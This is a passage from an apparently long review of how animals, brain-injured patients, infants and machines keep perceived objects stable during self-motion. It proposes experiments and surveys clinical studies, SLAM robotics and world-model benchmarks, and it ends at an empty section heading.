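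Several critics replied within the year. Brian Key and colleagues doubted that the midbrain supports experience even in vertebrates, and the comparison with insects depends on the premise that it does. Shelley Adamo questioned whether Barron and Klein had explained consciousness or redefined it. Malte Schilling and Holk Cruse, who work on walking robots with an internal model of their own bodies, suggested setting experience aside and asking whether an animal can use its model to plan ahead. Their suggestion is the most useful for designing a test, since planning, unlike experience, can be observed in behaviour.

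If an animal meets the stability indicator just by compensating for its own movement, then flies and larval zebrafish meet it. Almost every animal that moves about and has good eyes would probably meet it too, because it could hardly steer otherwise. Someone who agrees with Barron and Klein may be happy with this result for insects. But the indicator would then barely distinguish between animals, and a signal that adjusts one reflex would count as evidence of experience.

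The alternative is to require evidence of a stable scene, in which several objects keep their places through different kinds of movement and the animal can use those places for different purposes. This standard is closer to Pennartz's situational survey, but no animal has clearly met it in an experiment. Even the monkeys in the laser task showed only that they could correct the position of one spot across one kind of saccade. Most people will be sure that a monkey sees a stable room, but more because monkeys resemble us than because of any test of stability.

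The stricter standard seems better, provided it is the same for every species. It would be unfair to credit a monkey but not a fly with a scene for correcting one signal.

### A test for a stable scene

The animal, for example a mouse, would move freely in a round arena with screens for walls and floor. Cameras would track its head, and a computer would redraw the picture for its current viewpoint, so that virtual objects seemed to stand at fixed places in the arena. In 2017, John Stowers, Andrew Straw and colleagues described such equipment for mice, zebrafish and flies.

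At first the mouse stands still and looks at six large objects. On some trials nothing moves, on some a single object moves, and on some all six move together. The mouse learns to go to one feeder if anything moved and to another if nothing did. A correct choice earns the same food at either feeder, so the mouse has no reason to prefer one. This stage also confirms that the mouse can see the motion.

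Next, the mouse runs past the objects, and its own movement shifts their images on its retina for the first time in the experiment. These early trials are the most important. If the mouse has learned to respond to motion on its retina, it will report that the stationary objects moved, but if it sees them as stationary, it should choose the "nothing moved" feeder straight away. The experimenter should give no food for either answer on these trials, because the mouse might otherwise learn a rule for running trials that has nothing to do with how the scene looks.

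The experimenter then adds occasional probe trials, also without food, on which the image shifts by more or less than it should. If the mouse runs at 20 centimetres per second past a stationary object 40 centimetres directly to its side, the object's image should sweep backwards at half a radian, or about 29 degrees, per second. The computer can multiply this speed by any gain. At a gain of 0, the object travels alongside the mouse and its image does not sweep. At a gain of 2, the object moves backwards as fast as the mouse runs forwards.

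| Gain | Speed of the image | Motion of the object in the arena | Answer from retinal motion alone | Answer if the mouse allows for its run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 degrees per second | 20 cm per second forwards | Nothing moved | Moved |
| 1 | 29 degrees per second | None | Moved | Nothing moved |
| 2 | 57 degrees per second | 20 cm per second backwards | Moved | Moved |

A gain of 0 is the most informative test, because the mouse has to report movement when the image is still. Testing gains closer to 1 would show how large a mismatch the mouse accepts, and the experimenter could compare this with results from people on the same equipment.

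The decisive probes shift the whole scene with the same gain. If a mouse runs at 20 centimetres per second and the gain is 1.5, it sees exactly what it would see if it ran past a stationary scene at 30 centimetres per second, so it can detect the mismatch only by using a signal about its actual running speed. Changing a single object is not enough, because some cells in the retina respond when an object moves differently from its background, and a mouse could pick out the odd object without using any information about its own movement.

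The design has to exclude several other ways of getting the right answer:

- Reflexes that steady the eyes or head could reduce the motion of the image. The experimenter should record both, calculate how the image actually moved on the retina, and compare trials on which that motion was the same. Going to a feeder is also not something that these reflexes could produce.
- Virtual objects have no smell. Both feeders should always contain food, so that the smell of food does not reveal the answer.
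- The mouse might compare an object with a mark on the wall. The walls and floor should therefore show random dots that change between trials, and on the whole-scene probes they should shift with everything else.
- Memory for places would not help if the objects stood somewhere new on every trial and stayed in view until the mouse had finished its run.
- Running changes the state of the whole brain. *Walking humans and running mice* warns that whisking and other face movements accompany running and can cause large changes in neural activity. A useful control is to replay the picture from an earlier run while the mouse is running at a different speed. Running and image motion are then both present but do not match, and the mouse should report that the objects moved.

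### One corrected signal or a scene?

A mouse could pass all the tests so far with a single correction tuned to running straight ahead. To test for more than that, the experimenter should change the movement without retraining the mouse. The mouse might turn on the spot, or a platform might carry it slowly past the objects. Some loss of precision on the platform would be normal, since people also do worse when a chair turns them. But if the mouse reported that every stationary object had moved, its correction would be specific to the movement it had practised, much as a fly's seems to depend on the kind of turn.

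Another test is to compare the mouse's errors for near and far objects. Suppose the mouse registers only 90% of its running speed. Every object, near or far, should then look stationary at a gain of 0.9, because the mouse expects all the images to move 10% too slowly. If near objects looked stationary at one gain and far ones at another, the mouse might be using separate corrections or misjudging distance. Researchers could also silence part of the mouse's pulvinar, as Cavanaugh and colleagues silenced the relay in monkeys, and see whether the errors for all the objects shifted together. A shared error would show that the corrections rely on a common estimate of the animal's own movement. A scene requires a common estimate, but several independent reflexes could also use one.

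The last stage therefore tests whether the mouse can use the positions for something new. In separate sessions, it learns that a high tone means water at the cone and a low tone means food at the cylinder. In the test, it runs past both objects and some others, the screens go blank, and then a tone sounds. The mouse could not have known while running which object would matter, so it had to keep track of both, and it now has to approach one of them from a place where it has not been before. This stage does depend on memory, so it needs the control that Helen's test lacked, in which the mouse waits for the same time without running.

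The clearest evidence that a mouse perceives a stable scene would be that it reported stationary objects as stationary on its first runs and noticed when the whole scene shifted by the wrong amount. It would do this for several kinds of movement, and could then find whichever object it turned out to need. A mouse that corrected only a single signal for its own movement would succeed more narrowly. It might pass only for the movement it had practised, or need food rewards to learn each new case. Or its eye and head movements might compensate perfectly for its own movement, while its choice of feeder still depended on the uncorrected motion on its retina.

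Other species would need their own versions of the test. A pigeon could peck one of two keys, a monkey could use a bar, and a bee, which readily learns to fly to a colour for sugar water, could choose between two coloured feeders. Bees would probably find the last stage hard, but if a bee passed every stage, we would have as much reason to credit it with a stable scene as we would a mouse that passed.

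## Could it reveal consciousness in patients who cannot respond?

A mouse can show what it perceives by running to a feeder, but many people with severe brain injuries cannot move on purpose. Patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, which doctors used to call the vegetative state, open their eyes and have sleep-wake cycles but show no sign of awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show such signs inconsistently, for example by following a mirror with their eyes. Doctors distinguish these conditions mainly with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a bedside examination that covers hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal.

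### Following commands without moving

Some patients who seem unaware can follow instructions in their heads. *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) traces this discovery to a young woman diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. In 2006, researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis during a functional MRI (fMRI) scan, and her brain activity resembled that of healthy people doing the same. Following commands in brain activity but not in behaviour is called cognitive motor dissociation, although most of the experts whom Schnakers and colleagues surveyed prefer "covert awareness".

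In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien, Allanson and colleagues tested 353 adults at six centres with fMRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed commands in their brain activity. Some of the 241 were in a minimally conscious state and already showed other signs of awareness, so the 25% is not the share of seemingly unconscious patients who are aware. The published percentages imply that about 140 patients seemed unaware, and that about 28 of them (20%) followed commands in their brain activity.

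The tests also missed many patients. Another 112 could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, but only 43 of them (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG. The tasks require minutes of concentration, so a patient can be aware and still fail. The share of patients with cognitive motor dissociation ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, which used different methods and recruited different patients.

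More recent studies of patients in intensive care give somewhat higher rates. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* measured changes in blood oxygen through the scalp and found responses to commands to move the tongue in 8 of 23 unresponsive patients (35%). In October 2026, Columbia University Irving Medical Center announced in *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* that people who did not respond at the bedside had used EEG to speed up a beeping tone by trying to open and close their right hand, and to slow it down by stopping. According to Arab48's *بدون جراحة* (2026), 13 of 41 patients (32%) managed this, including all eight who had shown cognitive motor dissociation on a separate test. Four of the 13 regained consciousness before leaving hospital, compared with one of the other 28.

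But some of these methods produce false alarms. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) applied ten published analyses to EEG recordings from patients who had received no commands. Seven wrongly flagged at most 7% of the patients, but the other three flagged between 14% and 23%. Repeating one of these three raised the share of patients flagged at least once from 14% after one run to 63% after seven.

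Another of the three is the entry criterion from a study by Naomi du Bois and colleagues. Faro de Vigo's *Una nueva tecnología detecta consciencia oculta en pacientes que no responden* (2026) reports that 73.8% of patients in that study reliably changed their brain activity when they imagined movements. Gorenshtein and colleagues tested their version of the criterion on patients who had received no commands. The criterion alone flagged 22% of them, but only 2% when a positive result also had to beat the same analysis with shuffled labels. Some of the 73.8% may therefore be false alarms, although the two versions differ in several details.

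All these tests require a patient to hear an instruction, understand it and keep following it. A test of perceptual stability might only require the patient to look around. This is the main reason to consider one, even though the stability indicator was designed for animals that can move.

### Replacing behaviour with brain recordings

In 2022, Farisco and colleagues doubted that the stability indicator would be of much use for these patients unless brain recordings could replace behaviour. They suggested looking for brain activity that shows a patient using a map of their own body, planning a response in space or planning a path. For path planning, they cited an experiment in which healthy people planned paths they had not learned beforehand. The task depended on the hippocampus working with part of the prefrontal cortex. They proposed trying it, or a simpler version, with patients who have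 cognitive motor dissociation and with others.

Planning a path would be good evidence of something like Pennartz's situational survey, but it has little to do with perceptual stability. Someone lying still with their eyes closed can plan a route through their childhood home. The task also requires instructions, so it would miss many of the patients that the tests of command-following miss.

Bertoni, Ricci and colleagues have since tested a measure related to the body map, in *Multisensory integration in peripersonal space indexes consciousness states* (2026). They played sounds near or far from the body, sometimes with a touch. The brain combines sound and touch differently when the sound is close. Their index measures this difference from EEG activity at 20 to 30 cycles per second, and the person does not have to do anything.

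In healthy people, the index was present during waking. The researchers woke participants about nine times a night and asked what they had been experiencing. The index was present before they reported dreams, but not before they reported no experience, at least outside REM sleep, the stage with the most dreams. Among 72 patients, those with a higher index tended to score higher on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (a correlation of 0.35) and to recover better (0.43). Six of the seven patients above a strict cut-off recovered well, but so did 13 patients below it.

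The index is promising because it distinguishes dreaming from dreamless sleep in people who can describe their experience when they wake. The patients' results are harder to interpret, because only five of the 72 had a true disorder of consciousness according to a bedside examination of movement. The index also does not test stability, since participants did not have to compensate for any movement. A simple extension would be to turn the patient's head between sounds, which changes a sound's direction relative to the ears but not its distance from the hand. If the index still depended on the distance from the hand, the brain would have taken the turn into account.

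*Advancing the science of consciousness* (Farisco, Evers and colleagues, 2026) proposes using fMRI to look for signs of a visual illusion in patients who cannot say what they see. Two dots that blink alternately can look like a single dot moving back and forth. When people see this movement, activity appears in the part of the primary visual cortex that represents the path between the dots, although nothing is there. At the time of the review, nobody had looked for this activity in such patients. Finding it would show that the brain interprets its input, which is more relevant to the indicator for illusions than to the one for stability.

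The review's other suggestion, virtual reality, is more useful here. A headset can control what a patient sees while tracking their eyes. In one study, this method detected startle, fixation and pursuit more sensitively than the usual examination. According to the review, when a person's virtual body moves unexpectedly, their EEG shows a response like the one to a word that does not fit its sentence. If the brain responds similarly when the surroundings move unexpectedly, researchers may be able to test perceptual stability without any behaviour beyond eye movements.

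### What the usual eye tests measure

Doctors already use patients' eyes to assess consciousness. The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised counts visual fixation (keeping the eyes on an object) and visual pursuit (following a moving one) as signs of a minimally conscious state. *Are visual functions diagnostic signs of the minimally conscious state?* describes other scales that test pursuit differently. On one, the examiner says "look at me" and moves their face from side to side. On another, the patient's eyes only have to follow a person from the midline to one side.

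Pursuit is evidence of more than a reflex, but not that the patient perceives a stable world. Suppose a ball moves to the right at 10 degrees per second and a patient's eyes follow it perfectly. The ball's image stays still on the retina, while the image of the wall behind it moves to the left at 10 degrees per second. To follow the ball, the brain can turn the eyes faster whenever the ball's image slips behind. To see the wall as stationary, it has to add the eyes' velocity to the velocity of the wall's image (10 − 10 = 0). The patient R.W. could follow a target but saw the background move, so a person can pursue a target without perceiving the background as stationary.

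Whether patients follow a target with their eyes depends strongly on what the target is. Estraneo, Marcello and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Assessment in Patients with Disorders of Consciousness*, describe a study in which 97% of patients in a minimally conscious state followed their own reflection in a mirror, 69% followed a person and 57% followed an object. *Assessment of visual fixation in vegetative and minimally conscious states* attributes the mirror's advantage to its personal significance. A mirror is therefore a good way to get a patient's attention, but a patient who follows it may still see the room behind it as moving.

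Eye trackers can pick up responses that examiners miss. For *Eye Tracking to Support Assessment of Patients with Prolonged Disorder of Consciousness*, Johansson, Möller and colleagues (2025) studied 12 patients. Estraneo and colleagues report that the tracker found visual responses in 46% of cases and the standard examination in 18%. They rate the certainty of such evidence as low because the studies are small and the assessors knew the patients' diagnoses. Fixation is also hard to interpret. In one study, patients in a minimally conscious state looked at the target 68% of the time, and patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome still did so 32% of the time.

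The vestibulo-ocular reflex steadies the eyes when the head turns, but it is not evidence that a patient perceives a stable world, because it is a brainstem reflex. Tarnutzer, Shaikh and Zee (2026) explain in *Ocular motor and vestibular examination in the unconscious patient* that in an alert person, a quick movement resets the eyes after the slow compensating one. This quick movement is absent in acute coma but may return in unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, so its return is evidence of arousal, not awareness.

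The other reflex is optokinetic nystagmus. When stripes drift past, the eyes slowly follow one stripe, jump back and follow the next. The reflex can reveal what an awake person perceives. Fujiwara, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry*, explain that when each eye views stripes drifting in a different direction, the reflex follows the direction the person sees at that moment. But this does not show whether a patient perceives anything. The reflex also does not distinguish a moving scene from a moving observer, since the eyes can follow the stripes in either case.

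### A proposed test

This test is only a proposal. The patient would lie awake wearing a headset that shows a textured scene, while an eye tracker follows their gaze and an EEG records their brain activity. They would receive no instructions. The test would use the saccades that many patients still make even when they cannot follow commands. The computer would keep the scene still during some saccades and make it jump during others. It would also make the scene jump while the eyes were still.

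For a saccade of 8 degrees to the right, the main conditions would be:

| Eyes | Scene | Shift of the image on the retina |
|---|---|---|
| Move 8 degrees right | Stays still | 8 degrees left |
| Move 8 degrees right | Jumps 4 degrees right | 4 degrees left |
| Move 8 degrees right | Jumps 4 degrees left | 12 degrees left |
| Stay still | Jumps 4 degrees left | 4 degrees left |
| Stay still | Jumps 8 degrees left | 8 degrees left |

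If the brain registered only the image on the retina, its response should grow with the size of the shift, so the response to the still scene would fall between the responses to the two jumps. If the brain allowed for the eye movement, it should respond less to the still scene than to a jump in either direction. This pattern would be hard to explain by the size of the image shift alone. It should also hold for larger and smaller saccades, because the scene stays still however far the eyes move.

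The jumps with still eyes show whether the patient's brain responds to a displaced scene at all. Without such a response, the rest of the test would be meaningless. These jumps can also be compared with jumps of the same size during saccades. A jump of 4 degrees to the left changes the scene by the same amount whether or not the eyes are moving, but during a saccade the brain can recognise it only by separating it from the much larger shift that the saccade causes.

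The jumps need to be fairly large, because people often miss a jump that is less than a third of the size of the saccade. The display must also be fast enough to change the scene before the eyes land. Eye movements produce electrical signals that can obscure brain activity in an EEG, so the researchers should compare saccades of the same size and direction, and use only the recording up to the next eye movement. If a patient made one usable saccade every four seconds, 20 minutes would provide 300, or 100 for each of the three saccade conditions.

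Healthy volunteers would first have to show the expected pattern individually, not just on average. In some sessions they would also say whether the scene had jumped. If the brain response were equally strong for jumps they noticed and jumps they missed, it would reflect an automatic correction rather than what they perceived. To check for false alarms, the researchers should run the whole analysis on saccades during which the scene never moved, with made-up jump labels. The analysis should then flag no more than about 5% of people.

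Sedated volunteers are the most important comparison and the most difficult. Deep anaesthesia stops saccades, so the test would need light sedation. Researchers would interrupt the volunteers to ask whether they had been experiencing anything, as Bertoni and colleagues did during sleep. If the pattern is a useful indicator, it should disappear when people report no experience, while the response to jumps with still eyes remains. If the pattern persisted, the brain could produce it unconsciously. If sedation made saccades too slow or rare, the comparison would be inconclusive.

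The brain-injured comparison group should be patients with similar injuries who have regained the ability to communicate, and most of them would need to show the pattern. Patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome cannot serve as an unconscious comparison group, because some of them may be conscious. But researchers could ask those with cognitive motor dissociation to imagine opening a hand whenever the scene seemed to jump, and compare these answers with the brain responses to the jumps.

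### Why a negative result would mean little

A patient might fail this test for many reasons unrelated to consciousness. Damage to the eyes, optic nerves or visual cortex could prevent the brain from registering the scene. Damage to the nerves that move the eyes could make saccades too rare or irregular for the test. *What are Your Eyes Revealing?* notes that damage to one parietal lobe can abolish the slow phase of optokinetic nystagmus when the stripes move towards the damaged side. The parietal lobe also helps to update locations across saccades, so the same injury could affect the proposed test. Alertness also varies, and a patient may be aware in the morning but not in the afternoon.

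Even a patient who sees reasonably well may be conscious without perceiving a stable world, as R.W. was during smooth pursuit. Farisco and colleagues suspected in 2022 that patients with disorders of consciousness might have very unstable experiences and be unable to keep a percept steady. If so, the conscious patients whom doctors are most likely to miss would also be the most likely to fail a test of stability. In their 2026 review, Farisco and colleagues add that a patient who fails a visual test may still consciously hear or feel.

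### Infants

Infants cannot describe what they see either, but healthy ones look at what interests them, so researchers can measure where and how long they look. In 1987, Philip Kellman, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke tested 16-week-old infants in a moving chair. When the chair carried them around a stationary object, they paid about as much attention to it as infants sitting still paid to a stationary object. When the object moved with the chair, keeping the same position relative to the infant, they paid more attention, as infants usually do to moving things. This second condition is much like the one in the mouse test in which an object travels alongside the animal. The results suggest that infants can allow for some movements of their bodies by about four months.

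The ability to allow for eye movements when planning an action seems to develop over a similar period. In 1997, Rick Gilmore and Mark Johnson showed infants two targets in quick succession and recorded their saccades. Suppose the first target is 10 degrees to the right of where the infant is looking and the second is 10 degrees to the left. After looking at the first, the infant must move their eyes 20 degrees left to reach the second. If the brain used only the second target's original position on the retina, the eyes would move 10 degrees left and stop midway between the targets. Between about three and seven months, infants became more likely to make the correct movement.

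The ability to remember a place after a larger movement develops later. In 1978, Linda Acredolo taught infants to expect something interesting at a window on one side of a room, then moved them across the room so that the window was on their other side. At six months, they tended to turn the way they had learned, towards the wrong window. By 16 months, they mostly turned to the correct one. This task depends on memory for places as well as perception, so the younger infants may have seen a stable room even though they turned the wrong way.

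These ages do not show when consciousness begins. A three-month-old who fails to correct for a saccade can still feel hunger or pain, and the infants in Kellman and colleagues' experiment may have allowed for the chair's movement without being aware of the object. But infants could help validate the proposed test for patients. Researchers could check whether the brain response to a displaced scene appears at about the age when infants begin to correct for their saccades. If it appeared months earlier, it would probably reflect a simpler process than the one that guides their eyes.

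## How well do machines keep objects in place?

Infants take months to learn to allow for their own movements, but robots have had a method for doing so since the 1990s. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) addresses a circular problem. A robot in an unfamiliar room needs a map to work out where it is, but it can't draw a map unless it knows where it was when it measured each thing. SLAM estimates both together:

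P(xₜ, m | z₁, …, zₜ, u₁, …, uₜ)

This is the probability that the robot is at position xₜ at time t and that the landmarks are where the map m places them, given all the sensor readings (z) and motor commands (u) up to that time.

The robot updates the estimate in two steps, prediction and correction. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner rolls straight towards a table leg and measures positions from its starting point. Its range sensor has placed the leg at 300 centimetres, with a typical error of 10 centimetres. The robot then commands its wheels to move it 100 centimetres forward. Wheels can slip, so this movement has a typical error of 20 centimetres.

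The prediction uses only the command. The robot should now be at 0 + 100 = 100 centimetres, and the leg should be 300 − 100 = 200 centimetres ahead.

To correct its prediction, the robot measures the distance again and gets 212 centimetres, 12 more than predicted. The robot may have rolled less far than it should have, the leg may be farther away than on the map, or the new reading may be wrong. A Kalman filter, a standard method for this step, divides the discrepancy among these three sources in proportion to the square of each one's typical error.

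| Source of error | Typical error | Squared | Share of the 12 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's position | 20 cm | 400 | 8 cm |
| Leg's position on the map | 10 cm | 100 | 2 cm |
| New reading | 10 cm | 100 | 2 cm |

The robot therefore estimates its own position as 100 − 8 = 92 centimetres and the leg's as 300 + 2 = 302. The leg is now 90 centimetres closer to the robot, at 210 instead of 300, but its position on the map has changed by only 2 centimetres because the motor command served as a corollary discharge.

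Many robot vacuum cleaners use some version of this method. When the robot returns to a table leg after moving around the room, it matches the leg to the one already on its map and uses the match to correct the rest of the map. Helen failed to make this kind of match with the tape. The robot can also drive to a place its sensors are not pointing at, which is roughly the other behavioural sign in the stability indicator. Hardly anyone thinks a vacuum cleaner is conscious, so these robots are the simplest challenge to the indicator.

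The challenge is weaker if the indicator requires a situational survey. The robot uses its map for little besides cleaning and returning to its charger, and many models record only which patches of floor are free. Such a robot keeps a table leg in place on its map without representing it as a table leg. Standard SLAM also assumes that landmarks do not move, so the robot has to discard readings from a passing dog as errors or track the dog separately.

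### Networks that learn to do it

Pennartz and colleagues thought in 2019 that building a robot that treats objects as stationary while it moves would take substantial work. They cited a possible exception, a network that Ali Eslami and colleagues at DeepMind had presented in 2018. They seem to have overstated the difficulty, since robot vacuum cleaners that mapped rooms were already on sale.

Eslami's network received a few images of a simulated room, along with the camera's position and direction for each. It converted each image and viewpoint into a list of numbers, added the lists, and used the sum to draw the room from a new viewpoint. The network learned to do this without labels for the objects. But the simulator supplied the exact camera positions, so the network did not have to estimate how far it had moved, which is half of the problem that SLAM solves.

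In 2022, Andrea Benucci gave image-recognition networks a movement signal closer to a corollary discharge and trained them on pictures that shifted as they would on a moving retina. These networks learned faster and coped better with noise than networks without the signal. Some of their units came to respond to movement in ways that resemble recordings from animals during saccades. The result shows that movement signals help to keep an object's identity stable, but it doesn't show that they keep its position stable, because a network can recognise a dog wherever its image falls without representing where the dog is.

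### Generated worlds

A generative world model produces video frame by frame in response to commands such as "step forward" or "turn left". If the viewpoint turns away and comes back, objects will be where they were only if the model generates them there, because the video doesn't show a real room.

Early models were bad at keeping objects in place. Willison (2024) noted that one public model lost the player's location and generated a new world whenever the player looked straight up or down. Google DeepMind's Genie 2, announced in December 2024, could redraw things that had left the view. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024) reported that Genie 2's worlds stayed consistent for up to 60 seconds, although most examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds.

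Its successor, Genie 3, stays consistent for "a few minutes", according to Parker-Holder and Fruchter's *Genie 3* (2025). But TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* later reported that Google had told game developers it was around a minute. Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* puts its limit at two minutes, double that of Genie 3, which also implies about one minute for Genie 3. Even within Genie 4's limit, details drift and objects suddenly change or vanish, according to TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*.

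These models keep objects in place mainly by reusing what they have already shown. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* explains that Genie 3 uses up to a minute of earlier detail to generate each new frame. Genie 4 also uses Google's Gemini language models to plan steps and check frames. The user's commands stand in for self-motion, and the model has to learn from its training videos how each command should change the picture.

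### Leaving and coming back

It is harder than it sounds to measure whether a generated scene stays the same. If the camera barely moves, the last frame will resemble the first even if the model has no memory. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, dealt with this by comparing three kinds of frame pairs from the same video. One pair shows a place before the camera leaves and after it returns. Another is the same length of time apart but does not involve a return. The third is only a few frames apart. The score is:

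(similarity on return − similarity without a return) ÷ (similarity a few frames apart − similarity without a return)

Suppose frames a moment apart have a similarity of 0.9, frames far apart usually have 0.5, and frames from before leaving a place and after returning to it have 0.7. The score is then (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the frames before and after a return are no more similar than frames far apart usually are, and a score of 1 means they are as similar as frames a moment apart.

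Gu and colleagues started from 100 scenes and sent the camera along three routes through each, producing videos of about 480 frames. They tested seven video models and, for reference, WonderWorld, a system that builds an explicit three-dimensional scene.

| System | What it draws on when the camera returns | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| WonderWorld | Three-dimensional scene | 1.510 |
| DreamX-World-Memo | Earlier frames with an overlapping view | 0.706 |
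| HY-WorldPlay | Earlier frames with an overlapping view | 0.485 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | Earlier frames with an overlapping view | 0.403 |
| Lyra-2 | Earlier frames chosen by scene geometry | 0.310 |
| LingBot-World-2-Fast | Recent frames | 0.141 |
| LingBot-World-Fast | Recent frames | 0.100 |
| SANA-WM | Compressed running summary | 0.016 |

WonderWorld can score above 1 because it redraws almost the same picture when the camera returns to the same spot, whereas the picture changes a little between neighbouring frames as the camera moves. The four best video models all search for relevant earlier frames, but the models also differ in size and training, so the search may not explain their success. The DreamX team at Alibaba built both the benchmark and the winning model. Even this model did much worse when the camera returned by a long loop instead of retracing its path.

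The benchmark has no human score because people cannot generate video. Six people rated 210 of the videos for consistency, and their ratings correlated moderately with the benchmark's scores (0.55).

A model can do well on this benchmark by finding and copying an earlier picture. This works for a still room but not for one in which something is happening. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a cat that is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. When the camera returns, the cat should be on the bed. Across 9,600 videos from 23 models, the typical failure was that the event had not continued while it was out of view. Larger models were not necessarily better. In one model family, the score for the state of returning objects fell from 0.66 at 1.3 billion parameters to 0.62 at 14 billion.

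Lu and colleagues used a video-capable language model to answer yes-or-no questions about the results, and calibrated its answers with 2,547 human judgements. *World Observer* (2026) argues that such a model can tell whether an object's return looks natural, but not whether the object is in the right place, because that depends on where it went while out of view. Its solution is to generate a panoramic video alongside the ordinary one, to keep a continuous record of what happens outside the camera's view.

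These benchmarks mostly test memory for things out of sight, which is closer to object permanence than to perceptual stability. A model might fail them and still shift the image of a visible table correctly as the viewpoint moves past it.

### A memory that moves with the observer

Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Equivariant World Models*, built self-motion into the memory itself. Their model, FloWM, stores a grid of learned features that represents the floor from above, with the observer in the middle. Whenever the observer moves, the contents of the grid shift the opposite way. The model also has several copies of the grid, each of which moves at a different built-in speed to keep up with moving objects. The total shift in one step is:

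shift = object's movement − observer's movement

For example, if a stationary block is 3 cells ahead and the observer moves forward by 1 cell, the shift is 0 − 1 = −1, so the block is then 2 cells ahead. If the block moves forward at the same speed as the observer, the shift is 1 − 1 = 0 and it stays 3 cells ahead. Remapping uses the same subtraction, so a cup at 8 degrees should land at −2 degrees after a 10-degree saccade. Unlike remapping, FloWM also shifts the parts of the grid that the observer cannot see.

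Lillemark and colleagues tested how much the self-motion shift matters by removing it. In a simple world of drifting handwritten digits, this raised the model's average error over 20 predicted frames from 0.0005 to 0.123, about 250-fold. They also tested a version whose memory did not shift at all but which received the observer's movements as an extra input. Its error was still 0.113. This version had the equivalent of a corollary discharge but gained little from it, because nothing in its design used the signal to shift what it had stored.

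In a simulated three-dimensional room with sliding blocks, FloWM processed 70 frames and then accurately predicted the next 210 using only the observer's actions. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to read the blocks' positions from the memory. The probe was right 96% of the time for FloWM and less than 1% of the time for two video models without a shifting memory. FloWM could also plan a path to a red block. In eight trials, it finished an average of a quarter of a cell from the best position, while the two other systems finished 4 and 6 cells away.

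McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, found that these results depend on how one reads the memory and on how the blocks move. They located 89% of the out-of-view blocks with a powerful probe that could read the whole grid, but 66% with a simple probe that could read only one cell at a time. The powerful probe had apparently worked out some of the positions itself by combining information from several cells. When blocks moved diagonally, a movement not built into FloWM, the released model located only 4% of them, and further training raised this to 11%.

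The researchers compared FloWM with a tracker that uses Kalman filters and stores each block's position and speed as numbers. The tracker located 93% of the diagonal blocks, but it had an unfair advantage because the simulator gave it the positions of the visible blocks. It also failed with faster blocks until the researchers added those blocks' speed to its list of possible speeds. Both systems could track moving objects only if the objects moved in ways the systems' designers had allowed for.

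FloWM's observer also moves in steps of exactly one cell and turns of exactly 90 degrees. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) describes a more flexible design. Its model learns to predict how each action will move what it has stored, and shifts the contents before writing anything new. It then replaces stored content only where its new prediction requires a change.

### Video from a moving camera

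Multimodal language models, which accept images or video as well as text, have to infer the camera's movement from the pictures, because someone else carried the camera and the model receives no motor commands. The model usually stores a sequence of encoded frames sampled from the video instead of a map, so an object remains available only as long as the frames showing it do.

In December 2024, Jihan Yang and colleagues published VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos filmed by people walking through real rooms. One type of question is whether the sofa would be to the left of someone standing by the stove and facing the television. People scored 79% overall, and the best model scored about 45%. People answered about 95% of the direction and route questions correctly and lost most of their points on estimates in metres.

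The researchers also asked a model to place the objects it had seen on a 10-by-10 grid. It got about 64% of the distances between neighbouring objects right but did worse with objects farther apart. It seems to have had several local layouts rather than the single, unified layout of the whole room that a situational survey requires.

Models improved quickly after that. In late 2025, Shusheng Yang and colleagues reported a score of 67.5% for a fairly small model that they had trained on spatial questions. But Ellis Brown and colleagues showed in the same year that a model can learn to answer many of the questions without the video, for example because rooms and furniture tend to have typical sizes. Yang's team also inserted odd objects into videos and asked their model in which order the objects had appeared. Its accuracy fell from 38% for ten-minute videos to 6% for hour-long ones. Newer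 models have probably improved on these scores, but a higher score on VSI-Bench would be convincing only if the same model did badly without the video.

### Why robots need a stricter test

Pennartz and colleagues accept that machines could in theory be conscious, but they give two reasons why a machine that meets the behavioural indicators might not be.

A fast machine could seem to an observer to have an overview of a room without forming one. Some chips modelled on the brain run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real neurons. Whenever it had to make a decision, a fast machine could scan the objects around it one at a time, without combining them into a survey. If it needed a thousandth of a second for each object, it could check 100 objects in a tenth of a second. Pennartz and colleagues leave open whether such a machine might have a different kind of consciousness.

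Their other reason is that engineers may have programmed the behaviour in advance. They mention Asimo, a humanoid robot that could kick a football into a goal at a museum in Tokyo but would repeat the same movements at the next show. Engineers could also program a robot to give "not seen" responses like those of the monkeys with blindsight. So Pennartz and colleagues want to see machines improvise when circumstances change. They compare this with orcas that make waves together to wash a seal off the ice, where each orca must take account of the seal, the ice and the other orcas. They recommend watching a robot for a long time in varied and unfamiliar situations, much as biologists watch wild animals. In 2019 they knew of no robot that came close to passing.

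Watching a machine for a long time would help rule out fixed routines, but it would not be enough to rule out fast scanning, because a machine could scan just as well in an unfamiliar building. SLAM is also a general method rather than a fixed routine, and it works in rooms its programmers have never seen. An observer therefore needs to interfere with the machine's movements and examine what it stores.

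### A proposed test for machines

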